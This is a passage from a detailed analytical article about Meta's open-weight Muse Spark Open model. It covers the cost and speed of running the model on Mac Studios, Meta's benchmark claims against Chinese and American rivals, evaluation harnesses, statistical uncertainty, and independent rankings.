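Long contexts also slow down the writing, because the chip has to read the whole cache for every token. At 65,536 tokens the cache is about 16 gigabytes. By the estimate above, that would reduce the speed on two machines from 25 tokens per second to about 22, which few users would notice. Two machines can also fit a full window of a million tokens in memory, but unless the model's attention skips part of the cache, they would have to read 266 gigabytes per token and would write fewer than seven tokens per second, which users would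 probably find unpleasantly slow.

Owners have had little time to check any of this, since Apple only started taking orders for the 512-gigabyte machine on 28 October. Some have measured smaller models. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) lists a result for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single 256-gigabyte machine. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the model processed the prompt at 4,100 tokens per second and generated 96.5 tokens per second. This shows that the chip can handle long contexts, but it is a weak guide to the speed of Muse Spark Open, because the Qwen model used only 156 gigabytes at its peak and didn't have to communicate with a second machine. The owner had turned on multi-token prediction, in which the software predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together.

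### What Meta and Apple each did

Meta trained the model and wrote Muse Code, the harness it used on the Macs. Apple makes MLX, the RDMA driver and JACCL, and it ran the speed tests. The adapter that lets MLX run Muse Spark Open is also part of the MLX project. In *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache*, Ben (2026) reports that Apple helped Meta optimize the model for the Mac Studio, and finds this surprising because the two companies often argue about privacy and the App Store. Neither company has said how many people worked on the optimization or who wrote which part of the code.

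Apple and Meta both had something to gain from a good result, because Apple sells the machines and Meta wants people to use its model. That is no reason to think the speeds are wrong. MLX and the weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the test, and Apple would look foolish if customers got half the speed. However, the companies chose what to show, and they used a short prompt for the headline figure.

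Meta's own evidence consists of two demonstrations, the changes to the Ice Cubes app and the video editing in DaVinci Resolve. Meta says both ran entirely on the Macs.

Apple's test measured only how fast the model generated tokens, while Meta's demonstrations required it to complete whole tasks. To change a real app, the model has to find the right files, write code that compiles and respond to errors. The video task also required it to understand images. If Meta used the same four-bit version as Apple, that version evidently still works well enough to complete at least some long tasks. Meta writes of "shipping" the changes to Ice Cubes, but doesn't say whether the app's maintainers accepted them, how long either task took, how many attempts failed or how often a person stepped in. Meta could have chosen its two best results from many, so the demonstrations don't show how often the setup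 would succeed on a buyer's own work.

Meta's claim that this is the first model in its class to run on a desktop is also doubtful. A volunteer converted Inkling, a larger model with 975 billion parameters (41 billion active), for people with two Macs of the previous generation. That version came with a warning about flaws and a request for reports on whether it worked at all, so Meta may still have been the first to get such a model running properly.

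### Quality lost to four-bit weights

Apple's test measured speed, waiting time and power, but not the quality of the answers, so it can't show how much quality the model loses when its weights are compressed from 16 bits to 4.5.

Developers usually find that large models lose little on ordinary benchmarks after careful four-bit quantization. Some rounding errors push a result up and others push it down, so they partly cancel out. But small losses can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right, and quantization lowers its chance of success at each step from 99.5 to 99 percent. Its chance of finishing would fall from 61 to 37 percent. Real agents can notice and correct many of their mistakes, so the true effect would be smaller, but it could fail to show up at all on a benchmark of short questions.

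To find out, someone would have to give both versions the same long coding tasks, with the same harness and reasoning effort, and compare how many each completes. Most owners of two Macs can't do this because the 16-bit version needs four, but they could try an eight-bit version. With scaling factors, it would take up roughly 840 gigabytes, so it would fit on two machines with some room for the cache. It would round the weights far less but generate text more slowly, because the chip would have to read more data for each token.

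### What it costs

The 512-gigabyte Mac Studio costs $22,299 with one terabyte of storage and up to $29,799 with 16 terabytes, according to Miller (2026) in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Customers who ordered on 28 October could expect delivery between late November and early December. Most of the price is for memory, since upgrading from 96 gigabytes costs $15,500, or $37 per gigabyte. That is about 3.9 times what the same upgrade cost in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

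The two machines that Meta recommends therefore cost $44,598 before tax, and four cost $89,196. Four machines with 256 gigabytes of memory each may be a better option than two with 512. Pandey (2026) notes in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* that two of the smaller machines cost less than one of the larger. Four would therefore provide the same total memory as the recommended pair for slightly less money, with twice the total bandwidth, and each would have to store only about 123 gigabytes of weights. If they ran as fast as the four machines in Apple's test, they would be 47 percent faster than the recommended pair. However, the cheaper machines can come with fewer graphics cores, which would make long prompts slower, and four computers are more trouble to set up than two.

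Even so, it is hard to save money this way. Two 512-gigabyte machines generating 25 tokens per second day and night for three years would produce 2.4 billion tokens, and the hardware would cost about $19 per million. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts per machine with the smaller models. At that power, a million tokens would use 6.7 kilowatt-hours, which cost about a dollar at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If someone used the machines for only four hours a day, the hardware cost per token would be six times as high, or $113 per million tokens. In 2025, companies that hosted large open-weight models usually charged less than $10 per million output tokens.

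A full comparison would also count the tokens the model reads. Hosts charge for these separately, usually at a much lower rate, and agents read far more than they write. Counting these tokens favors the Macs, but probably not by enough to change the result for someone who uses them a few hours a day.

Hosts can charge so little because they serve many people at once. When a server reads an expert's weights, it can use them for every token that needs that expert at that moment, whereas a Mac with one user reads them for a single token. An office that shared the Macs would get some of this benefit. Apple tested one request at a time, so its results don't show how many tokens per second the Macs could produce for ten people.

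Buying hardware looks even worse compared with a subscription. Viticci, who calls the 256-gigabyte model a dream machine for local agents, concedes that several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription would cost less and work better. At $200 a month, the price of the two larger Macs would cover more than 18 years of that subscription.

People who buy them anyway will mostly have other reasons. Viticci mentions privacy, training one's own versions of a model, and the fact that it is cool. For a business, privacy is probably the strongest reason. A law firm that isn't allowed to send client documents to an outside company can't use a hosted model at any price, so $45,000 may be quite reasonable for it.

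## Meta's own benchmark table and the claim to be the most capable US open model

Meta's main evidence of how well Muse Spark Open performs is a table of benchmark scores, which it published with the weights. The model beats its Chinese rivals on some of the tests and loses to them on others, including the main coding tests.

### The rivals

The table includes three Chinese models, all of them open-weight:

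- Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, a comparison by a cloud engineer. It came out on 16 July 2026.
- GLM 5.3 comes from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI and also in Beijing. It came out on 18 August. Aleinikov calculates that its weights, at eight bits each, fit on one server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Such a server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so GLM 5.3 has at most about 1.1 trillion parameters.
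- Qwen3.8 comes from Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud company. Its full name is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which means that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them per token.

The American rivals, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, are weaker. Inkling is a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Nemotron 3 Ultra comes from NVIDIA, which said in December 2025 that the model would have about 500 billion parameters.

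Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are about three times as large as Muse Spark Open, and Qwen3.8 uses more than twice as much computation per token, so it would be unsurprising if they were better. GLM 5.3 is much closer in size to Meta's model, so it is harder for Meta to attribute GLM 5.3's results to size.

### What the tests ask a model to do

These are the main results from Meta's table. Higher is better on every test.

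| Test | Kind of task | Muse Spark Open | Chinese rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 76.4 | Kimi K3 85.0, GLM 5.3 83.9, Qwen3.8 82.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long software projects | 60 | Kimi K3 68, GLM 5.3 67 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional documents | 1,401 | All three higher |
| JobBench | Office work by agents | 61.8 | GLM 5.3 61.4 |
| MCP-Atlas | Choosing and using tools | 89.2 | Qwen3.8 84.5 |

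Terminal-Bench gives an agent jobs to do through a command line, where users control a computer by typing text instructions. A typical job is to set up a server so that any file a user sends to it appears on a web page. When the agent says it has finished, a test program sends a file and checks whether the page shows it. The agent gets no partial credit, and its method isn't graded. The score is the percentage of jobs that pass. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 percent and Kimi K3 scored 85 percent, so Meta's model failed more than one and a half times as often.

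DeepSWE also tests programming, but on longer software engineering tasks. By Meta's figures, two Chinese models that were already available score seven and eight points higher on it than Meta's model, though Meta writes that its model "excels at long-horizon tasks, complex software engineering, and multi-step reasoning".

GDPval-AA rates models by comparing their work on tasks that have no single correct answer. The tasks come from OpenAI's GDPval, which is based on real work in 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or building a budget spreadsheet. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has two models do the same task and asks another AI model which result is better, without telling it which model made which. It turns many such comparisons into ratings like those of chess players. Under the usual formula, a model that is d points ahead of another should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))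 of their comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time and a lead of 20 points means 53 percent.

A rating of 1,401 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reports in *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026) that all three Chinese rivals have higher ratings. Such ratings also depend on the judging model's biases, which may, for example, favor longer documents or neater formatting.

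MCP-Atlas is Meta's best result among these tests. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools such as a calendar or a database. A task might be to find which of two customers has spent more this year and how far that customer is from the nearest warehouse. The model has to choose the sales database first and a map second, because it can't look up the distance until it has identified the customer. A grader then checks the answer against a list of facts it should contain. Muse Spark Open failed 10.8 percent of the tasks, about 30 percent fewer than Qwen3.8, which failed 15.5 percent.

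MCP-Atlas comes from Scale AI, which Wang cofounded and Meta partly owns. Meta may well have better access than its rivals to people who know how the test works, so the same lead on a tool-use test from another organization would be more reassuring. The connection doesn't make the result wrong, since other companies also report MCP-Atlas scores and half of the tasks are public, which lets any developer practice on similar ones.

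Muse Spark Open leads by 0.4 points on JobBench, which tests agents on work tasks. According to 智东西, it also leads on some knowledge tests and on some tests where the model uses tools to answer questions about images. The coding and office tests don't measure its ability to take in sound and video, an ability that will matter to some users.

### How Meta ran the tests

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness. Aleinikov reports that Meta ran the rival models in its own harness, and that Z.ai and Moonshot both publish higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models than Meta does. Differences between harnesses can produce such gaps without anyone cheating. If one harness stops commands after two minutes and another after ten, a model that tries to compile a large program can fail in the first and pass in the second. Harnesses also differ in the command format they require,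 how much of a long error message they pass on, and whether they let the model check its work before it finishes.

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that changing only the memory and processing power available to each task could move a model's score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench by six points. That is more than the 5.6-point gap between Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.8.

Models also tend to do better in the harness they trained with. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with Muse Code, so if its test harness works like Muse Code, Muse Spark Open had trained under similar conditions and its rivals had not. This makes Meta's losses more believable than its wins. If Kimi K3 wins by 8.6 points in Meta's harness, it would probably win in a neutral one too, whereas Meta's 0.4-point lead on JobBench could easily disappear.

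Meta used a different rule for the first Muse Spark. According to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, from April, Meta normally used the higher of a rival's published score and the score Meta got when it tried to reproduce that result. For coding and agent tests, it used the published scores where it could. Under that rule, the new table would have included the higher Terminal-Bench scores from Z.ai and Moonshot, and Muse Spark Open would have looked further behind.

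Published scores come from each company's preferred setup, so a table of them compares the best that each company could achieve. Picking the higher of two published scores for a rival gives that rival a slight advantage. If the two scores differ only through random noise of two points, this adds about 1.1 points on average. Running every model in one harness avoids this, but the comparison is fair only if the harness suits all the models equally, and no such harness may exist. The best solution is to run every model in several harnesses and publish all the results, though this costs much more.

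Reasoning effort can also change a score. In April, Meta set its own model and all the rivals to their highest effort, but that setting can mean very different amounts of work for different models. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Muse Spark Open wrote about half as many tokens as GLM 5.3, according to Aleinikov. Meta's model would probably do better relative to GLM 5.3 if both were held to the same number of tokens. Full effort is the better comparison for a user who only cares about getting the right answer, though someone who pays by the token might prefer to compare the models at equal cost.

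The number of attempts matters too, because a model that fails a task once may pass it the next time. The Terminal-Bench scores contain a clue about this. Version 2.0 of the test had 89 tasks. If version 2.1 has the same number, then all four scores in Meta's table fit three attempts at each task, or 267 attempts per model:

| Model | Passes out of 267 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 227 | 85.0 |
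| GLM 5.3 | 224 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 219 | 82.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 204 | 76.4 |

No whole number of passes gives a score of 85.0 with one, two, four or five attempts per task. Four scores are unlikely to fit three attempts per task by coincidence. The shared fit also supports Aleinikov's report that Meta ran the tests itself, since three rival companies would be less likely to have all chosen the same number of attempts.

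### Whether a gap of 0.4 points means anything

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks people might give a model, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. Knowing how much scores usually vary from sample to sample helps in judging a gap between two models.

If two models are about equally good and get different results on a fifth of a benchmark's pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is roughly √(0.2/n), where n is the number of tasks. The standard error is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

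Muse Spark Open and GLM 5.3 are effectively tied on JobBench, where their scores differ by 0.4 points. On a test with 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.2/500) = 0.02, or two points, so a convincing gap would be about four points. A gap of 0.4 points would be only two tasks. A test would need about 50,000 tasks to make that gap convincing, and no agent benchmark is close to that size. If JobBench gives partial credit, fewer tasks could be enough, but still far more than agent benchmarks usually have.

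The 4.7-point lead on MCP-Atlas is more reliable. The test has 1,000 tasks, 500 of them public, and the lead is large enough to rule out chance whether the scores cover all the tasks or only the public ones. The harness or how the answers were graded could still have contributed to it.

Terminal-Bench has the opposite problem, a large gap on a small test. With 89 tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points, so a convincing gap would be more than nine. Averaging three attempts lowers the error somewhat by removing some of the luck in each attempt, but it doesn't add tasks. Kimi K3's lead of 8.6 points is close to the nine-point threshold, and Qwen3.8's lead of 5.6 is clearly below it. On this test alone, one could reasonably doubt that Qwen3.8 is better at programming. But Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 also lead on DeepSWE, and all three Chinese models lead on GDPval-AA, so it is much less likely that their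 leads across these different sets of tasks are due to luck.

Companies can save readers this arithmetic by publishing the uncertainty. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers the July model, has one appendix on harnesses and settings and another on sample sizes and confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range that probably includes the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If Meta printed one next to each score in its tables, few readers would treat a 0.4-point difference as important.

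### "The most capable US open-weight model to date"

Wang's claim has four parts, and each of them rules out some competitors.

"US" rules out the most. On the Intelligence Index, a composite score from Artificial Analysis, Muse Spark Open had 39 points at its release. Here are the scores of the models in this comparison:

| Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 |
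| Qwen3.8 | China | 40 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 39 |
| Inkling | US | 26 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 23 |

A 13-point lead over Inkling is large enough that the details of the index hardly matter. Someone could design a test that Inkling wins, but a sensible mix of tests probably wouldn't put it ahead overall.

智东西 puts three more Chinese models ahead of Meta's: MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, with 46 points; Ling-3.1-flash, from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, with 41; and Step 5 Preview, from the Shanghai startup StepFun. That makes six, which is why 智东西 asks in its headline whether Muse Spark Open would come only seventh in China. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model, has the same score as Meta's.

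Limiting the claim to US models also excludes European ones. Lambert notes that the French company Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4, with an index score of 38. If Meta had claimed the most capable Western open-weight model, it would still have been right, but by only one point, and a change of harness could easily cause a larger difference.

Wang's claim makes sense if "US" means that an American company trained the model from the start, which is also how Lambert uses "American-made". A looser definition could include Chinese models that US companies have modified. In 2025 the American company Perplexity gave some extra training to R1, a model from DeepSeek in China, and published the result. If a US company did the same with Kimi K3, the new model would probably beat Muse Spark Open, though most people would still call it a Chinese model with American changes.

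"Open-weight" excludes the closed American models, including Meta's own. Lambert estimates that Meta's safety training lowered the model's score on the index by only one point, which puts the closed Muse Spark 1.2 at 40. So on this measure, Muse Spark Open was behind the closed version of 1.2, as well as 1.3 and Wonder. That doesn't matter to someone who needs to run a model on their own hardware, because they couldn't download any of those closed models.

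The term also settles the comparison with Beam, the other American model from that week. Reflection had announced Beam and its scores, but the weights weren't available yet when Lambert wrote on 17 October. Lambert also considered Meta's model the smarter of the two.

"Most capable" is the vaguest part of the claim, because it depends on the choice of tests. That choice makes little difference among the American models, where Meta's lead is so large, but it matters a lot in the comparison with GLM 5.3. A company that wants an agent to look things up in 30 systems might reasonably choose Muse Spark Open for its MCP-Atlas score, while one that wants an agent to write software should probably choose GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3, at least if it goes by Meta's table. 凤凰网's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted the same split between tools and coding on the morning after the release.

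The phrase "to date" limits Wang's claim to 15 October 2026. That limit is reasonable, but it can make a release look better than it is when competitors haven't released a model recently. By then, Kimi K3 was three months old and GLM 5.3 was two months old. Lambert points out that people in the industry were already asking what the makers of those models had been doing since. He had also heard rumors of several more strong American open-weight models, so Wang's claim could soon be outdated even among American models.

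With these limits, the claim was true when Wang made it. Lambert thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese open models shrank "roughly by half" that week. On the index alone it shrank by more, from GLM 5.3's 19-point lead over Inkling to its six-point lead over Muse Spark Open. The weaker claim, that Meta's model rivals the best Chinese ones and sometimes beats them, is true for tool use and roughly true for office work on JobBench, but not for coding, which Meta says it built the model for.

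### Llama 4 and the value of published weights

People had a particular reason to check Meta's numbers. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. That rating put the model second, but it belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which gave long, cheerful answers full of emoji. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

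Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers missed it, and LMArena said Meta should have been clearer. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had just left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark answers.

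Because the weights are published, anyone can download Muse Spark Open, run it on Terminal-Bench and see whether it scores about 76, without having to trust that Meta tested the same version it released. Public weights didn't prevent the trouble with Llama 4, but they made it easy to discover, because LMArena could test the released version of Maverick within days.

Early signs suggest that Meta did not take its published scores for Muse Spark Open from a much stronger private version. Artificial Analysis gave the public version a score of 39, which is about what one would expect from Muse Spark 1.2 with some extra safety training. If the private version had been much stronger, the public one would probably have scored lower.

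The open weights also make it possible to avoid the argument about harnesses. Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 are open-weight like Muse Spark Open, so a university or testing firm can run all four models on the same machines, in a harness that none of the four companies wrote. It could give each model the same number of attempts and publish every command the agents ran. Testers can use the same harness for closed models too, but they have to trust the company that the model behind the API hasn't changed between tests.

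Anyone who repeats the test should use Meta's own files, or at least find out which version a hosting company runs. A host may have compressed the weights to four bits to save money, which could lower the score. Because Terminal-Bench has so few tasks, the result is also likely to differ by a few points even if Meta ran the test correctly.

It is harder to find out whether a model was trained on the answers to a benchmark. The weights help a little here too, because researchers can use them to calculate the exact probability the model assigns to any text. If a benchmark lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If the original order gets a clearly higher probability, the file was probably in the training data. This method works best on base models and on text that was repeated in training,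 and Meta has published only the finished model, so a negative result wouldn't prove much.

Tasks written after a model's training ended are a better check, because a model that memorized old answers will do much worse on them, while one that learned the skill will do about as well as before. Muse Spark 1.2 came out in August 2026, so its main training must have ended by then, although the later safety training could have added newer material. Tasks written after Meta released the weights on 15 October avoid this problem, because the released weights can't have been trained on them.

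## Independent rankings since the release

The main outside result for Muse Spark Open is its score of 39 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The firm ran the model at xhigh, the model's highest reasoning effort, according to 智东西. On the day Meta released the weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) had just named NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the leading American open-weight model, with 26 points, a position Muse Spark Open took within a day.

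Artificial Analysis has also tested the closed Muse Spark models, but those results are an imperfect substitute where there are none for the open model. Even Muse Spark 1.2, the closest relative, lacks the open model's extra safety training. Lambert thinks this training lowered the index score by one point, but that score is an average over many tests. The drop could be much larger on a task that looks dangerous, such as recovering the password of a locked file, because the model may refuse to do it.

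A closed model's score can also depend on the rest of the company's service. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for deployed systems with fallbacks, which usually means another model answers some requests. Muse Spark 1.3 got its best-known score at an effort setting called max, which Muse Spark Open doesn't have.

### How the Intelligence Index is composed

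Version 5 of the index, released on 27 October, is a weighted average of nine tests. The details below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. "Private" means the tasks or the answers are secret, so developers can't train on them.

| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 91 | 15% | Yes |
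| AutomationBench-AA | Automating work in business software | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source projects | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 66 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 70 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
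| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

The private tests make up 60 percent of the index. Nearly all of the index is English text, so Muse Spark Open's ability to understand sound and video doesn't raise its score.

The scoring rules matter as much as the subjects. GDP.pdf gives a model credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion on a list, with an average of about 13 criteria per list. A model that meets each criterion 92 percent of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks, which is roughly what the best models score. AA-Omniscience gives two thirds of its weight to correct answers and the rest to avoiding false ones, so a model that declined every question would still get five index points.

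Several of the tests are small, which limits how precisely the index can rank models. On a test with 70 tasks, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about six points. If AA-Briefcase behaves roughly like a pass-or-fail test, the standard error for the whole index is at most about 1.7 points. A lead of one or two points could easily come from the choice of tasks.

### Why Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 and then 37

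Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the best models get close to full marks or when it finds more realistic ones. It did this three times in less than two months:

- Version 4.2 (4 September) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) also doubled the private share to 40 percent, to make it harder for AI companies to game the index.
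- Version 4.3 (7 September) brought in AutomationBench-AA in place of a test on banking tasks and moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. This was the version in use when Muse Spark Open came out.
- Version 5 (27 October) added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, revised three other tests and dropped three more, among them GDPval-AA.

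Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on 2 September, two days before the first of these changes, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Six weeks later, Muse Spark Open scored 39. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the model Meta gave away was 23 points worse than one it was selling.

Artificial Analysis now lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 37, two points below Muse Spark Open's 39. This doesn't show that the open model is better, because the 37 is almost certainly a version 5 score and the 39 is from an earlier version. Even the older Muse Spark 1.2 scored about 40 on version 4.3. When version 5 came out, no model with downloadable weights scored more than 32 on it, which would put Muse Spark Open at least five points behind 1.3 on the same tests.

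Older models show the same effect. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), published in April, gave the first Muse Spark 52 points, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), published three months later, gave it only 43. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) ranked Nemotron 3 Ultra as the top American open-weight model in June, with 47.7 points. Its score had fallen to 23 by the time Meta released Muse Spark Open.

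Changing one test can move the index by several points. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open passed 76.4 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Amazon (2026), which tested the model for the launch of a rival, found that it passed only 5.1 percent of version 4.0. If the test had a weight of 10 percent, switching from the old version to the new one would reduce its contribution to the index from 7.6 points to 0.5, so the same model would lose about seven points.

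No simple table can convert scores between versions, because each model loses a different number of points. GLM 5.3 fell from 45 in version 4.3 to 32 in version 5. A model that does well on the new science tests would have fallen by less.

### Why the gap between open and closed grew from 3 points to 12

On version 4.3, the best closed model was 3 points ahead of the best open-weight one. On version 5, the lead was 12 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from Moonshot, at 46. Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind.

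The change in the gap from 3 to 12 points must come almost entirely from the tests. The 3-point gap presumably refers to the result of 23 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth on the index. Version 5 came out four days later, too soon for Kimi or its closed rivals to have changed much.

The larger gap could still be accurate. Easy tests push scores together because a model can't get more than full marks. In Amazon's results on an early version of GDPval-AA, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.8 and Muse Spark Open 86.3, so they look almost equal. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus scored 61.2 and Muse Spark Open 1.0. An index made of tests like the early GDPval-AA would show a small gap however far apart the models were on difficult work.

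Another possible cause is that more of the index is now private. If makers of open-weight models practice on public tasks more than others do, private tests should lower their models' scores more. The published scores allow a rough check. The last column shows how much each test adds to the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, calculated as the difference in their scores on that test times its weight.

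| Test | Private | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46 | 28 at most | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

These four tests account for about 11 of the 12 points, and the two public ones for about 7, so test secrecy can't be the main explanation. Kimi also beat Opus on the private AutomationBench-AA and every closed model on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0. A test's subject seems to matter more, since Kimi is far behind in science and expert knowledge but roughly level in command-line work and office automation.

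Benchmark secrecy may still matter for open-weight models in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The difference may be because models have trained on public tasks, or because the private benchmarks are harder or cover other subjects.

That analysis measures the gap in months, which avoids some of the problems with points. If a new test is harder for every model, scores will fall, but the date when a closed model first reached a given level may not change much. Epoch AI, a research institute with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, which in points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

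The trend depends on the choice of tests. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to open models' lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that they would catch up on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this and repeated the analysis on 18 separate tests. On those, the average lag barely changed over the period, staying just under five months.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo and the American title

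*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that open-weight models still trailed closed ones on 3 December. It measured the lag with the Progress Index, a separate score that Artificial Analysis launched in October to put models from different years on one scale. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337.

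Raschka measures the lag between open and closed models by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by one every day until a better open model appears. It would have been 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Kimi launched without its weights. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind their best internal work could be longer.

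Muse Spark Open was the leading American open-weight model for at most 47 days, until Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Raschka gives Ergo 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 reached in June. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

It may have lost the title even earlier to Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from Thinking Machines Lab. Amazon's launch table includes both models and Mistral Large 4. Amazon ran many of the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it took others from independent leaderboards:

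| Test | Who ran it | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Independent | 70.0 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 49.7 |
| AA-Briefcase (rating) | Independent | 1,615 | 1,527 | 1,347 | 1,281 |
| DeepSWE | Amazon | 74.2 | 67.3 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Amazon | 46.2 | 12.9 | 30.1 | 5.1 |

The independent results alone put Ergo ahead of Muse Spark Open. By the usual formula for such ratings, its 334-point lead on AA-Briefcase means it would win 87 percent of their comparisons. Inkling 2 Small beats Meta's model on all of the 12 tests in Amazon's full table except AutomationBench-AA. Mistral Large 4 beats it on all 12, though it trailed by a point on the Intelligence Index in October. Of the new Western models, only Reflection's Beam is generally weaker than Meta's.

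Amazon's figure of 5.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is so low that Amazon may not have run the model properly. But Amazon's 56.6 on DeepSWE is fairly close to Meta's own 60, so its setup can't have been bad in every respect. Harder tasks also magnify small differences between models. Suppose that passing one task in version 4.0 is like passing several version 2.1 tasks in a row. GLM 5.3 scored 83.9 percent on the old version in Meta's test and 36.9 percent on the new one in Amazon's, which implies about 5.7 old tasks per new one. Muse Spark Open, which scored 76.4 percent on the old version, should then score about 22 percent on the new one (0.764 to the power of 5.7). This rough calculation suggests that compounding explains only part of the drop. The rest could come from Amazon's harness or from training that fitted the old tasks too closely.

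If Amazon's figures are roughly right, Muse Spark Open scores well below GLM 5.3's 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. GLM 5.3's leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and AutomationBench-AA together account for 4.5 index points, so Muse Spark Open would score only 27 or 28 even if it matched GLM 5.3 on the other six tests. It also trails GLM 5.3 on AA-Briefcase, so its real score is probably lower.

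Ergo also ranks first among American open-weight models on the Agent Arena Index, which covers only agent tasks. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that it leads Inkling 2 Small by four points. If the scale works like chess ratings, a four-point lead means winning 50.6 percent of the time, which is practically a tie. Ergo is fourth among all open models on the index and 32nd overall, and Inkling 2 Small is stronger in general chat. Either one may well be the best American open-weight model, depending on the use, but it is hard to make a case for Muse Spark Open.

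### Cost per task

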